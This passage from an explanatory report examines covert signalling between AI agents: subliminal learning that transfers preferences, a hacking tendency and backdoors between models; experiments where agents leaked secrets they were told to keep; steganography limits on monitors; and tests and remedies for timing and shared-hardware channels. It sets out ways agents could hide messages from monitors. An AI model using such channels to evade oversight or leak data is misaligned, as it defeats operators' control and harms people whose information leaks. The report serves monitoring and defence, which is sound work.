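Information can also pass between models when one trains on what another has written. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues called this effect subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main experiment, in which Cloud's team prompted a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, although the team had filtered out any reference to the animal. The effect also occurred when the training data was computer code or written reasoning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud's team found it in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

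In Blank and colleagues' explanation, a prompt to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction. The shift changes the teacher's answers about animals and slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student that learns to imitate the numbers acquires a similar shift, and the preference comes with it. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher as it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student. Reversing the corresponding shift in a trained student removed more than half of the trait-related behaviour.

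In the original experiments, the effect depended on the teacher and student networks having the same settings before training. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that this is necessary because networks with different initial settings would associate the same pattern of numbers with different traits. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found exceptions in small models that had not been trained to chat. They counted how often a student's preference for the target animal exceeded that of every student in a control group.

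When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students passed this test, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both their starting point and the order of their training data, 19% passed, still far more than expected by chance, with a median increase of 0.8 points. A shared starting point therefore greatly strengthens the effect for number sequences, but is not essential. Some of the strongest transfers between different models came after training long enough to weaken the student's general language ability, so the effect may be weaker in practice.

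The studies' findings also differ on where in the numbers the information lies. Cloud and colleagues found that shuffling the numbers largely destroyed the effect, which suggests their order matters. Tang and colleagues created sequences that preserved only how often the teacher used each number. These retained 40–92% of the effect in Pythia models but only 5–36% in OLMo models. An auditor who compares number frequencies might notice something odd in one model's output and miss it in another's.

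The teacher's numbers look like a cue under the biologists' definition. They depend on the teacher's preference and they change the student, but nothing in the experiments suggests that the teacher wrote them to change the student. It would have produced the same numbers if nobody had trained a student on them. Like the pause over late payers' files, the numbers could become a signal if training rewarded the teacher for their effect.

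A cue can still do harm. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the transfer of a new ability, a tendency to hack in a task for agents, and a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off). The effect was sensitive to the precise set-up, and it also depends on the receiver. Tang and colleagues found that some versions of a model passed on preferences well but acquired them poorly, while others did the reverse. A test with one student therefore cannot establish that a teacher's data is safe for other students.

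### What the games leave open

In all these experiments with language models, the information was in what the models wrote. None tested whether agents would learn to signal through pauses or the load on a shared machine.

The agents in Dineen and colleagues' games also had good conditions for learning, because they met repeatedly, shared a reward and found out after every round whether they had succeeded. The researchers split some of the simpler games after round eight, when accuracy was 54%. Pairs that kept receiving feedback reached 88% by round 24, while pairs that stopped receiving it ended at 58%. Agents that work together only once, or whose rewards conflict, would find it harder to develop a code. However, they might not always need to develop one, because with some sets of sentences, separate copies of Sol agreed on which sentence should stand for which value before exchanging any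 messages.

Learning was also easier because there were only four possible secrets, so a random guess was right a quarter of the time. In a variant where the sender followed a fixed code that the receiver did not expect, accuracy after 24 rounds was 69% with 16 possible values and 3% with 64. With a code the receiver expected, accuracy was 100% for both. Some secrets have even fewer possible values, such as the yes-or-no facts that concern Schroeder de Witt.

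Small changes to the model or the task can greatly affect how often agents send hidden signals. Terra and Luna belong to the same GPT-5.6 family, yet one passed on the secret almost every time and the other hardly at all. In an earlier study by the same team, Sol agents met the researchers' standard for communication in all seven games where the sender was allowed to signal, but in only two of the 20 where it was told to keep the secret. The games with confidentiality also used a different report, monitor and form of feedback, so the instruction may not explain the gap. Sol leaked the secret in all ten runs of the later security game, so the low rate in the earlier study did not mean that it would rarely do so under other conditions.

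## What theory says a monitor can and cannot detect

A monitor that has only a log must decide whether the behaviour in it is innocent or carries a hidden message. It can raise a false alarm or miss a message, and the theory of steganography sets limits on how rare both errors can be at once. Those limits depend on assumptions that often don't hold for AI agents, which sometimes helps the monitor.

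### When no test beats guessing

In 1998 the cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed a measure of how well a message is hidden, and a journal version of his paper followed in 2004. Beneš and Böhme (2024), in *Kerckhoffs in Prison*, a study of what detectors know about senders, call it a fundamental concept in the field. The measure is the relative entropy between the cover distribution and the distribution of outputs that contain a message. If an innocent agent produces output *x* with probability P_C(x), and a signalling agent produces it with probability P_S(x), the relative entropy is

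D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂ [ P_C(x) / P_S(x) ].

This is the average evidence for innocence, in bits, that a monitor gains from one output of an innocent agent. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. If they are identical, every possible log is equally likely under both hypotheses, so any alarm rule flags innocent and guilty agents equally often, however long the log. Schroeder de Witt notes that perfectly hidden schemes exist for generative models, provided the sender and receiver share a suitable secret and the receiver can at least partly model the sender's output.

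The result covers only what the monitor observes. The agent whose pause, long or short, matches a private coin flip 90% of the time still makes half of its pauses long, as it would if it paused at random. A monitor that records only the pauses therefore has to guess whether the agent is signalling. A monitor that also records the coin flips can count the matches. If it raises an alarm at 19 or more matches out of 25, it will flag about 0.7% of agents that pause at random and miss just under 1% of those that signal. This check fails if the agents use a shared secret to scramble the message, because the pauses then no longer match anything the monitor has recorded.

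### How many observations a monitor needs

When the relative entropy is above zero, it determines how much evidence a monitor must collect. Let α be the false-alarm rate, β the share of signalling agents that the monitor misses, and *n* the number of independent observations. Then

α log₂ [ α / (1 − β) ] + (1 − α) log₂ [ (1 − α) / β ] ≤ n × D.

The right side is the relative entropy of the whole log, since the relative entropies of independent observations add. The left side is the relative entropy of the monitor's verdicts. Reducing a log to a verdict can lose information but cannot add any, so the left side cannot exceed the right. Ker (2010) uses this principle in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* to bound the errors of every possible detector.

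Suppose each observation differs from innocent behaviour by 0.001 bits, and the monitor must have both error rates at 1%. The left side becomes 0.98 × log₂ 99, or about 6.5 bits. The monitor therefore needs at least about 6,500 observations (6.5 / 0.001).

That is a minimum, and even the best test may need more. The table covers the case where an innocent agent makes a long pause exactly half the time and a signalling agent does so slightly more often. The last column uses the usual bell-curve approximation for the number of long pauses.

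| Share of long pauses when signalling | Difference per pause | Minimum from the inequality | Pauses the best test needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.029 bits | about 220 | about 530 |
| 51.9% | 0.001 bits | about 6,500 | about 15,600 |
| 51% | 0.00029 bits | about 22,500 | about 54,000 |
| 50.1% | 0.0000029 bits | about 2.3 million | about 5.4 million |

An operator who runs thousands of agents will want a false alarm rate far below 1%. At a rate of one in 100,000, the best test in the second row would need about 31,000 pauses instead of 15,600. Ker (2007) judged that detectors could not reach such a low rate from a single image or similar object unless the object was enormous or the hiding method was deeply flawed. He proposed pooling evidence from many objects, which for AI agents would mean combining many steps or runs. Three years later, he still listed how to pool evidence well as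 an open problem.

Steps in an agent's log are rarely independent, so pooling evidence across them also requires care. If a busy machine slows 100 steps in a row, the delays show little more than that the machine was busy, and a monitor that counts them as 100 separate pieces of evidence will raise too many false alarms. But dependence between steps can also reveal a signal, if the individual pauses look normal but their order is unusual.

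### Differences that no practical test can find

Cachin's measure describes what a monitor with unlimited computing power could detect. In 2002, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn's *Provably Secure Steganography* used a game to define what it means to hide a message from a monitor with realistic computing limits. The monitor may first examine any amount of innocent traffic. It then chooses messages for the sender to hide, receives either outputs that contain them or more innocent traffic, and has to identify which it received.

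A monitor's advantage is the difference between how often it labels an output "hidden" when the output contains a message and how often it does so when there is none. A monitor that applies this label to 51% of outputs with messages and 50% of those without has an advantage of 0.01. A scheme is secure if every monitor with a feasible amount of computing time has a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks extremely fast as the shared secret key gets longer.

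Hopper and colleagues proved that such schemes exist if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. The relative entropy in such a scheme can be well above zero even though no practical test can find the difference. So while every monitor needs at least the 6,500 observations in the example, one with limited computing power might fail however many it has.

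Hopper and colleagues stress a weak point in their proof, which assumes that the sender can draw perfect, independent samples of innocent traffic and can return to an earlier point and draw again. A person writing letters could not do this reliably, and a real monitor would exploit the mistakes. Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich write in *Provably Secure Steganography with Imperfect Sampling* that real schemes often break because their designers were wrong about what the sender could sample. They also show that a sender who knows too little about earlier traffic can fail catastrophically.

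The definition also covers timing. Each bit of traffic in the model has a timestamp, and the paper notes that people might hide a message in the timing of their emails and that an enemy might catch them by analysing that timing. A proof that the text conceals a message therefore does not protect the sender from detection if they take longer to write texts that contain messages.

### The square root law

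A sender who cannot match innocent behaviour exactly can still hide a message by making only small changes, but sending it is slow. In the table above, cutting the excess of long pauses tenfold, from one percentage point to a tenth of a point, means the monitor needs 100 times as many pauses to detect it. In general, the evidence in a log of *n* observations grows with *n* times the square of the deviation. To keep the risk of detection constant as the log gets longer, the sender has to shrink the deviation in proportion to 1/√*n*. The total number of changed observations, *n* times the deviation, then grows only with √*n*.

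Under the square root law, the number of choices an agent can safely alter grows only with the square root of the number it makes. If it can safely alter 100 of 10,000 choices, it can alter about 1,000 of a million, so the safe share falls from 1% to 0.1%. Ker suspected such a law after experiments in 2004 and first proved a version in 2006. In his simplest case, the cover is a string of independent random bits. If the payload grows faster than the square root of the string's length, a detector can become arbitrarily accurate. If it grows more slowly, every detector eventually does little better than guess. Ker, Pevný and colleagues tested the law on three real hiding methods in *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008), and Ker reports that the performance of detectors at the time followed it.

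*Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) proves a related law for noisy channels such as radio. The sender and receiver share a secret codebook, and both the receiver and the monitor hear the signal through random noise. The sender can reliably send a number of bits proportional to √n in *n* uses of the channel while keeping the monitor's combined error rates close to those of guessing. If the number of bits grows faster than √n, either the monitor eventually detects the signal with near certainty or the receiver can no longer read the message reliably. This resembles two agents signalling through delays on a shared machine, because random variation affects everyone who measures a delay. However, the proof assumes bell-curve noise, and delays on a busy machine may be distributed very differently.

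In the model of Bash and colleagues, the number of bits that can be hidden in *n* uses of a channel grows in proportion to √n. The total grows without limit, but the average per use approaches zero, so the hidden channel's capacity in bits per use is zero. Showing that the long-run rate must be zero therefore does not rule out a leak.

The law gives operators the most reassurance about bulk data. If the log is long enough, a monitor will detect agents that leak data at a steady rate and hide it imperfectly. But agents that need to pass on only one yes-or-no fact can spread it thinly over the same log, and each extra step makes it easier to hide.

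### Which assumptions hold for AI agents

The calculations so far assume that the monitor knows how an innocent agent would behave. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, argue that this is circular for the reasoning of language models, because a researcher collecting examples of innocent reasoning must already be able to tell which examples contain hidden messages. Normal reasoning also varies so much between models and training methods that a baseline from one may not suit another. Control runs like those Ghanem proposes help only if the agents in them are not signalling too.

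This mostly helps the sender. Beneš and Böhme describe how detectors perform worse when the cover they were trained on differs from the cover they inspect. A monitor of AI agents has one advantage over a prison censor reading letters, because it can rerun the same model on the same task thousands of times. It can therefore measure what the model usually does, but not whether that behaviour is innocent.

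Senders, like monitors, need to know the innocent pattern. Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, thought perfect hiding unlikely in complex covers such as digital media because neither the sender nor the monitor knows exactly how those covers vary. The monitor may still be able to detect hidden messages when both are uncertain. Ker, in *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information* (2010), found a parallel to the square root law for detectors with imperfect knowledge.

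Generative models make it much easier for a sender to hide messages in text, because a model's own probabilities define what it would innocently have written. Beneš and Böhme point out that the monitor must now decide which source of randomness produced an artificial object, rather than whether someone altered a natural one. An ordinary agent cannot exploit this on its own, because it does not control the random process that picks its words. It might be able to with tools, and Schroeder de Witt cites preliminary evidence that agents may be able to build secure hidden channels from public descriptions. Innocent timing should be harder to match than innocent text, because delays depend on hardware and on other programs that the agent may know little about.

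According to von Ahn and Hopper's *Public-Key Steganography*, parties who have never exchanged a secret cannot hide messages from a monitor with unlimited computing power, but they can hide them from one with realistic limits. They can also agree on a secret key without that monitor noticing. The method relies on public keys that the parties can look up. Schroeder de Witt reports a 2026 scheme by Vaikuntanathan and Zamir that doesn't need these keys if the agents' outputs are varied enough, though it doesn't protect the agents against an impostor.

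Copies of the same model share a great deal without exchanging anything, but the operator can usually discover what they share by running another copy and seeing how it interprets a message. A convention that agents learned together is harder to recover. Schroeder de Witt argues that an observer who cannot repeat the learning process generally cannot predict which of many possible conventions it produced. If agents can also prove their identity to each other in their hidden messages, an operator can no longer expose them by posing as one of them. An operator with a complete record of the agents' past exchanges, as Dineen and colleagues had, may still be able to work out the convention afterwards.

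The monitor in the theory also usually reads messages without changing them. Hopper and colleagues recall that some censors in the Second World War deleted innocent-looking sentences at random in case they contained hidden messages. An operator of AI agents can likewise reword messages or pad delays. Li and Craver (2011), in *A square-root law for active wardens*, show that the number of errors a monitor must introduce to derail a channel without a secret key grows no faster than the square root of the cover's length. If a message were spread over a cover 100 times as long, the monitor would therefore need to introduce at most about ten times as many errors, so the message would be less robust.

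Altering messages helps the monitor but does not guarantee success. Hopper and colleagues proved that hidden messages can survive a monitor whose power to alter them is limited. Schroeder de Witt says that none of the schemes he reviews has principled guarantees against a monitor that tampers at will, although some tolerate simple noise and agents could resend what was lost. Rewording can also make legitimate messages less useful, and it may leave a signal intact if the signal lies in the meaning rather than the choice of words.

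The standard theory does not cover the monitor's greatest advantage, which is access to the sender. Simmons's warden sees only the letters, but the operator of an AI agent also runs the agent and can record its computing environment, its private information and often its internal activity. A proof that no test on the messages can detect hidden signals does not rule out a test on these other records. Beneš and Böhme noted in 2024 that nobody had yet studied attacks on steganography through the sender's computing environment.

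### Why a limit on leakage may not limit harm

When an operator cannot detect a channel, Lampson's traditional fallback is to reduce the channel's capacity. Schroeder de Witt's strategic confinement argument, published in June 2026, is that reducing capacity protects against less than people assume.

He starts from Lampson's example of a service program that could leak a customer's data to the program's owner through the bill. Even if the customer cannot produce the bill herself and can check only that it looks plausible, she can calculate an upper limit on the leak by multiplying the channel's capacity per message by the number of messages. There is no reason to expect an ordinary program to use those few bits for the facts that would hurt her most.

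Now suppose the service and its owner are both agents that can reason about each other and know similar things about the world. Each can work out which fact in the data matters most, such as whether the customer is likely to default on a loan. That fact is the obvious choice for both, so they need no messages to agree on it. The channel has to carry only the answer, and one bit may be enough.

That bit can also select a joint action. Two agents might both know what each would do if an opportunity arose, and need only a "yes" to begin. Schroeder de Witt traces this idea to the economist Robert Aumann, who showed in 1974 how small private signals can coordinate players on one of several outcomes. The damage depends on the plan, which may be elaborate, and hardly at all on the length of the signal.

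Schroeder de Witt accepts that this is only compression, with the agents' common knowledge serving as a codebook. Security theory has always allowed for codes, and he argues that its limit on bits remains correct but that designers wrongly read it as a limit on damage. Specialists in information flow already weigh leaks by their value to an attacker, as he acknowledges, so his argument is new mainly in applying this point to confinement.

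In his account, a capacity limit supports a claim about harm only if at least one of three further conditions holds:

- The sender is not strategic, so it will not seek out the most damaging fact.
- The agents lack the common knowledge or conventions they would need to settle on a harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact, meaning the average number of bits needed to convey it.

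Capable AI agents are likely to fail the first condition, because planning and reasoning about others are part of what makes them useful. The evidence on the second condition is less settled. Schroeder de Witt cites studies in which language models converged on obvious choices without communicating, but preliminary work suggests that how reliably agents do this depends on repeated interaction and on what they already share.

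The third condition is very hard to meet for short facts. For a diagnosis that affects one in 100 people, the entropy of whether a person has it is only about 0.08 bits, so a channel that leaks 0.001 bits per step could exceed that in about 80 steps. A channel that stays below the entropy may still reveal too much. The pause that usually matches a coin flip carries only 0.53 of the coin's 1 bit, yet a receiver who acts on it will be right nine times out of ten. Schroeder de Witt also writes that the channel would have to carry almost no information about the harmful fact, which is the safer standard.

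The most promising reply is that agents send hidden messages to achieve something. Anwar and colleagues, who include Schroeder de Witt, argue that the value of a hidden message must eventually show in the receiver's behaviour. A monitor could therefore measure how the receiver's decisions differ from those of a trusted agent that lacks the code, a difference they call the steganographic gap. This could work even if the message itself is perfectly hidden. In the later paper, Schroeder de Witt argues that success depends on whether the behaviour becomes visible in time to prevent harm.

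That problem is more serious for some actions than for others. If a receiver makes hundreds of similar decisions, a monitor can collect enough of them to see a pattern, and may be able to stop the receiver in time to prevent most of the harm. If the receiver acts only once, the monitor has a single observation. That may be enough to detect something innocent agents almost never do, such as attacking another company's systems, but by then the attack has begun. A single refused loan would look like any other refusal, and the monitor might never have a reason to examine it.

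## Tests for signals in timing and shared hardware

Computer security specialists have looked for covert channels since the 1970s, and their methods also apply to AI agents that share hardware. Specialists list the resources through which one program could affect another, estimate how fast each could leak information, and monitor the channels they cannot close.

### Listing what agents share

Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983) set out a systematic way to find these resources. An analyst makes a table with a row for each attribute of a shared resource, such as a file's size, and a column for each operation that programs can perform. The analyst marks a cell M if the operation can modify the attribute, and R (for "reference") if it can reveal something about the attribute. An attribute is a potential channel if one program can perform an operation marked M in its row and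 another program can perform one marked R.

Suppose two agents share a disk, a cache (a small, fast store of recently used data) and a queue of jobs waiting to run. Both can perform all five operations in this table.

| Shared attribute | Save a file | Check free space | Fetch data | Submit a job | Check the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free disk space | R, M | R | | | |
| Contents of the cache | | | R, M | | |
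| Number of waiting jobs | | | | M | R |

Saving a file uses up disk space and fails if there is too little, so it gets both an R and an M. Fetching data also gets both, because it is faster if the cache already holds the data and may push something else out if it doesn't. All three rows contain an R and an M, so all three are potential channels. The disk and the queue are storage channels, because an agent can read their state directly. The cache is a timing channel, because an agent can learn what it holds only by measuring how long a fetch takes.

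Giving each agent its own disk allowance would split the first row in two and close that channel, because each agent could then detect only its own changes. Removing the "check the queue" operation might not close the third channel. If another program copies the number of waiting jobs to a status page, an agent can still learn about the queue by reading that page. In Kemmerer's method, the analyst traces such links and adds an R for each one until no new ones appear.

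The finished table shows only what agents could do, so it can't establish that they have signalled. A channel also requires some way for sender and receiver to start and coordinate, and Kemmerer warns that working this out takes imagination. The method is weaker on timing. Kemmerer gives criteria for timing channels, but *Detecting Covert Channels*, a University of Texas lecture, describes the method as working only for storage channels. A system's documentation usually lists what an operation changes, but rarely everything that could slow it down. Kemmerer also assumes that only one process is active at a time, whereas agents on modern hardware run simultaneously and can delay each other at any moment.

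### Capacity thresholds

Many channels are side effects of normal operation, so an operator has to decide which are worth closing. The US Department of Defense offered thresholds in *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of its 1985 criteria for trusted computer systems. The guideline classed channels faster than 100 bits per second as high-capacity, because that was roughly the speed of many computer terminals at the time. The department reasoned that a system was hardly secure if it could leak information as fast as a common device normally output data.

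The department considered a channel slower than 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings. Such channels were often deep in a system's design, and slowing them further could also slow the system for legitimate users. The department still wanted operators to be able, where possible, to audit the use of any channel that might exceed 1 bit every 10 seconds.

These thresholds reflect the burden of closing a channel and don't account for the value of the secret. They can help an operator decide which channels to deal with first, but they offer little protection for a yes-or-no fact, which can be leaked in a single bit. A channel running at 1 bit per second could leak 86,400 bits a day, or about 11 kilobytes. Even one running at 1 bit every ten seconds could leak 16 of the 512-bit encryption keys in Millen's example each day.

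### Testing for regular timing

An analyst can look for a timing channel by examining the gaps between events. Cabuk, Brodley and Shields (2004), in *IP Covert Timing Channels*, built a channel between two universities over the internet and tried to detect it. The gaps between its packets clustered around a few values because the channel ran on a fixed clock, while gaps in ordinary traffic varied more.

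Their regularity test works as follows:

1. Take 2,000 packets and divide them into windows of, say, 100.
2. Calculate the standard deviation of the gaps in each window, which measures how much they vary.
3. For every pair of windows, divide the difference between the two standard deviations by that of the earlier window.
4. Calculate the standard deviation of these ratios. A low score means that the amount of variation hardly changes over time, which is suspicious.

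Suppose the gaps in three windows have standard deviations of 10, 10 and 11 milliseconds. The ratios are 0, 0.1 and 0.1, and the score is about 0.06. If the standard deviations are instead 5, 20 and 60 milliseconds, the ratios are 3, 11 and 2, and the score is about 4.9.

With windows of 100 packets, the covert channel scored 4.6 on average, while averages for four kinds of recorded internet traffic ranged from 16 to 34. The test could separate the simple channel from ordinary traffic perfectly, but it was tried on only ten new samples of each kind of traffic. It failed when the sender switched between several time intervals or mixed in stretches of ordinary traffic. One innocent file transfer was also regular enough to score about as low as the channel, because such transfers often send data in a steady stream, as fast as they can.

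A second test was more robust. It sorts the gaps by length and counts how many are almost identical to the next one in the list. In the simple channel, 40% of neighbouring gaps differed by less than 0.5%, compared with 8–11% in web, file-transfer and remote-login traffic. Switching between intervals lowered the channel's figure only to about 35%. But at most of its thresholds the test raised a false alarm on one in ten samples without a channel, and when ordinary traffic made up half of the sample, it missed at least 87% of the channels. Hiding this way slows the channel in proportion to the ordinary traffic mixed in.

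### Entropy tests

*Detecting Covert Timing Channels* (Gianvecchio and Wang, 2007) uses entropy, which measures unpredictability in bits. Gaps that fall equally often into two bins, short and long, have an entropy of 1 bit. With eight equally common bins, the entropy is 3 bits, because log₂ 8 = 3. The entropy is lower if some bins are more common than others.

Their first test sorts gaps into 65,536 bins, with boundaries chosen so that ordinary traffic fills the bins evenly and therefore has high entropy. A channel that makes some gaps more common than usual fills the bins unevenly, which lowers the entropy.

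The second test uses the order of the gaps. If short and long gaps strictly alternate, their entropy is still 1 bit, but anyone who knows the previous gap can predict the next. The conditional entropy, which is the uncertainty left once the earlier gaps are known, is therefore zero. If a coin flip decides each gap, the conditional entropy is 1 bit. Real traffic usually falls in between, because busy and quiet periods make each gap resemble the ones before it.

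This test uses only five bins so that patterns are more likely to repeat. But a long pattern may still occur only once in a short log, which makes whatever follows it look perfectly predictable. Gianvecchio and Wang correct for this by raising the estimate according to the share of patterns that occur only once. With five bins, the highest possible score is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. A score close to this suggests something has removed the usual connection between neighbouring gaps.

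Gianvecchio and Wang tried the tests on three channels, using 100 samples of 2,000 gaps from each and the same number from ordinary traffic. The first was Cabuk and colleagues' channel, which switched between intervals. The second reused gaps from real web traffic in a different order. The third, JitterBug, added tiny delays to a person's keystrokes. For comparison, they also ran the regularity test and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard method that compares two distributions at the point where they differ most. They set every test to a false-alarm rate of 1%.

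| Test | Switching intervals | Reordered real gaps | Delayed keystrokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 100% detected | 2% | 1% |
| Regularity | 49% | 4% | 2% |
| Entropy | 100% | 2% | 100% |
| Corrected conditional entropy | 100% | 100% | 4% |

The regularity test did badly because scores for ordinary traffic varied so much. Web traffic scored 12.6 on average with a standard deviation of 23, since a single unusually steady window can produce a very large ratio. Keeping false alarms at 1% required a threshold of 0.34, almost the same as the first channel's average score of 0.33.

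Reordering real gaps left their lengths looking normal, so only the test of order detected it. The keystroke delays preserved most of the order but slightly distorted the lengths throughout their range, and only the first entropy test detected this. An operator would need to run both entropy tests to catch all three channels, and the false-alarm rate could then reach 2%. A hundred innocent samples are too few to show how the tests would perform at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Cachin's measure implies that a channel that reproduced both the lengths and the order of innocent gaps would pass both tests.

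### Detecting conflicts inside a processor

Agents on the same processor could affect each other in ways that don't appear in a network log. *CC-Hunter* (Chen and Venkataramani, 2014) proposed adding circuits to the processor to record conflicts, such as when one program waits for a component that another is using, or pushes another program's data out of a cache.

For components such as the memory bus, which carries data between processor and memory, CC-Hunter counts the conflicts in very short intervals. When a covert channel is running, some intervals contain far more conflicts than the rest. The detector calculates this busy group's share of all intervals with conflicts. In the channels Chen and Venkataramani examined, the share was at least 0.9, while in ordinary programs it was below 0.5. If the share is above 0.5, the detector checks whether the bursts recur over a period of up to 51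 seconds. For caches, it records which program displaced whose data and looks for a repeating cycle.

In simulations, the method detected channels through the memory bus, the cache and the circuits that perform division, at rates from 0.1 to 1,000 bits per second. The slowest cache channel showed up clearly only when the researchers analysed shorter stretches of activity. Such low rates are realistic, as Chen and Venkataramani cite two earlier shared-memory channels that ran at 0.49 and 0.2 bits per second. The Department of Defense would have considered those two rates acceptable in most settings.

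The detector raised no false alarms on 128 pairs of ordinary programs. Two mail servers running together produced bursts of conflicts, but their score stayed below 0.5. Even if the pairs were typical of real workloads, zero false alarms in 128 would be compatible with a true rate of about 2%. Chen and Venkataramani picked programs that were likely to conflict, which makes the result more impressive, but none of the programs was an AI agent.

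CC-Hunter can watch only two components at a time, and an administrator has to choose them. *Towards a Better Indicator for Cache Timing Channels* (2019) points out that CC-Hunter's cache detector needs the hardware to record in detail which program displaced whose data, which could make processors more expensive. The method also relies on repetition, so it would miss a channel that revealed a secret in one go.

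### Why normal timing is hard to define for agents

All these tests depend on knowing what innocent activity looks like. Agents work in bursts, and one may spend a minute waiting for its model to finish reasoning, then make a dozen tool calls in a few seconds. If an agent retries a failed request every ten seconds, its timing will look suspiciously regular. If it moves between unrelated tasks, successive gaps between its actions may lack the correlation that Gianvecchio and Wang found in web traffic, and the conditional entropy test could flag it. A hundred agents that start the same batch of work together could cause recurring conflicts on a shared processor without exchanging any information.

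An operator could set a separate baseline for each model, task and machine. Narrower baselines would fit better, but each would rest on less data, and a new version of the model could make them all out of date. Simulated workloads may not be a good substitute for recorded ones. Using their similarity test, Cabuk and colleagues found artificially generated traffic far more regular than recorded traffic, so a threshold based on one would have been wrong for the other.

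Controlled comparisons avoid much of this difficulty. To investigate the pause over late payers' files, an operator could give the agent pairs of files that differ only in whether they record a missed payment, present them in random order and compare the delays. This would test whether the pause depends on the missed payment, without the operator having to define normal timing. Because the files in each pair are the same length, length could not explain a difference in delay.

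### Audits of prompt caching

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a controlled comparison to test whether the response times of commercial language model services revealed information. Many services cache their calculations for the beginning of a prompt so they can respond faster to later prompts that begin the same way. If customers share this cache, a fast response may reveal that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

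The team sent a long prompt from one account, then measured how quickly the service began to respond to a similar prompt from another. They also timed prompts of new random letters, which the cache could not have contained. They collected 250 timings of each kind in random order and compared the two sets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This test had missed two of the three channels in Gianvecchio and Wang's trial, but here the researchers controlled the only systematic difference between the sets. They could therefore set a threshold so strict that a service without caching had a one in 100 million chance of being wrongly flagged as caching.

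A timing audit in September and October 2024 detected caching at eight of 17 providers. At seven of these, including OpenAI, unrelated customers shared a cache for at least one model. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini shared caches only within an organisation, as the companies had documented, which is good evidence that the audit works. However, the audit found no timing difference at DeepSeek, whose responses indicated that they had used cached data, so a negative result does not show that a service has no cache.

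The researchers could not reconstruct other customers' prompts. One difficulty was that checking the cache for a prompt meant sending that prompt, which could itself add it to the cache. An auditor of agents faces a similar problem whenever a measurement changes the shared resource.

Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024. At least five then made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation, and OpenAI stopped sharing the affected model's cache among all customers. The audit therefore describes these services as they were in late 2024 and may not be accurate now.

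The leaks were side channels and don't show that agents signal to each other. But the most common fix for customers' privacy may not isolate a company's own agents from each other, because agents in the same organisation can still share a cache. Gu and colleagues suggest that companies set up separate organisations for groups of employees who shouldn't have access to the same information. Operators could do the same for agents that are meant to work independently.

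### Remedies and their costs

The surest remedy is to stop agents from sharing caches and hardware. Gu and colleagues recommend giving each user a separate cache, and expect this to keep most of the speed gained from caching because different users rarely send prompts with long identical beginnings. Agents could lose more speed, since copies of an agent often start from the same long instructions. Separate machines cost more than separate caches because each machine needs enough spare capacity for its own busiest periods. Separating agents only in software may not be enough, as OpenAI found in its containment tests.

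Adding random delays takes fewer resources, but it slows legitimate work and does not close the channel. Cabuk and colleagues note that a sender who expects such delays can transmit more slowly to reduce their effect. The receiver can also average repeated measurements. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements, so if the random delays double in size, the receiver needs about four times as many measurements for the same accuracy.

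A provider can remove the information altogether by delaying responses that use the cache until they take as long as the others. Customers would lose the extra speed, but the provider would still save computing power.

Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, applies this idea to the messages that agents send out of a system. When the monitor only rounded the sending times, about a fifth of the timing channel's capacity remained. When it released messages at a fixed rate, the measured capacity fell to zero. However, a fixed rate delays messages. If a system releases one every ten seconds, a burst of 30 takes nearly five minutes to clear. Gaps when an agent has nothing to send can also carry information unless the system fills them with dummy messages. Metere's monitor can send these, but leaves them off by default because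 they are intrusive.

The monitor also limits how much hidden information could leave in the messages themselves. Each destination has an allowance that refills at a set rate, and the monitor deducts from it an estimate of how much each message could conceal. Once the allowance runs out, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages. It can also rewrite messages to destroy hidden content, for example by removing invisible characters or having a language model rephrase the text.

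Some of these changes could damage legitimate messages, such as those containing code or carefully formatted tables. By default, the monitor makes only changes that a reader would not notice and blocks obvious passwords and similar secrets. Its other checks only record what they would have done, so the operator can learn what is normal for each destination before switching them on. This helps only if the agents are not already signalling.

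In Metere's tests on text, the default settings removed 60% of the channels' capacity on average, and full enforcement removed all of it. The default settings left four of the hiding methods intact, although the monitor flagged every message that used them. Metere, who is affiliated with the software company Enclawed, wrote both the monitor and the hiding methods, and ran 20 trials of each method. The results are therefore encouraging for known methods but are weaker evidence about methods an agent might invent.

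Metere accepts that an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message at all. The monitor also checks only what passes through the system's exit, so two agents on the same machine could still learn from each other's processor use without sending any message that the monitor could delay or rewrite.

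## How animal behaviour research shows that a behaviour is a signal

Measurements of a shared machine can show that one agent's activity affects what another can observe, but not whether the second agent uses what it observes, or whether the first acts as it does because the second uses it. Ethologists, who study animal behaviour, face the same two questions and cannot ask the animals. Their strongest evidence comes from experiments that change what a receiver perceives and record what it does next.

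### Competing definitions

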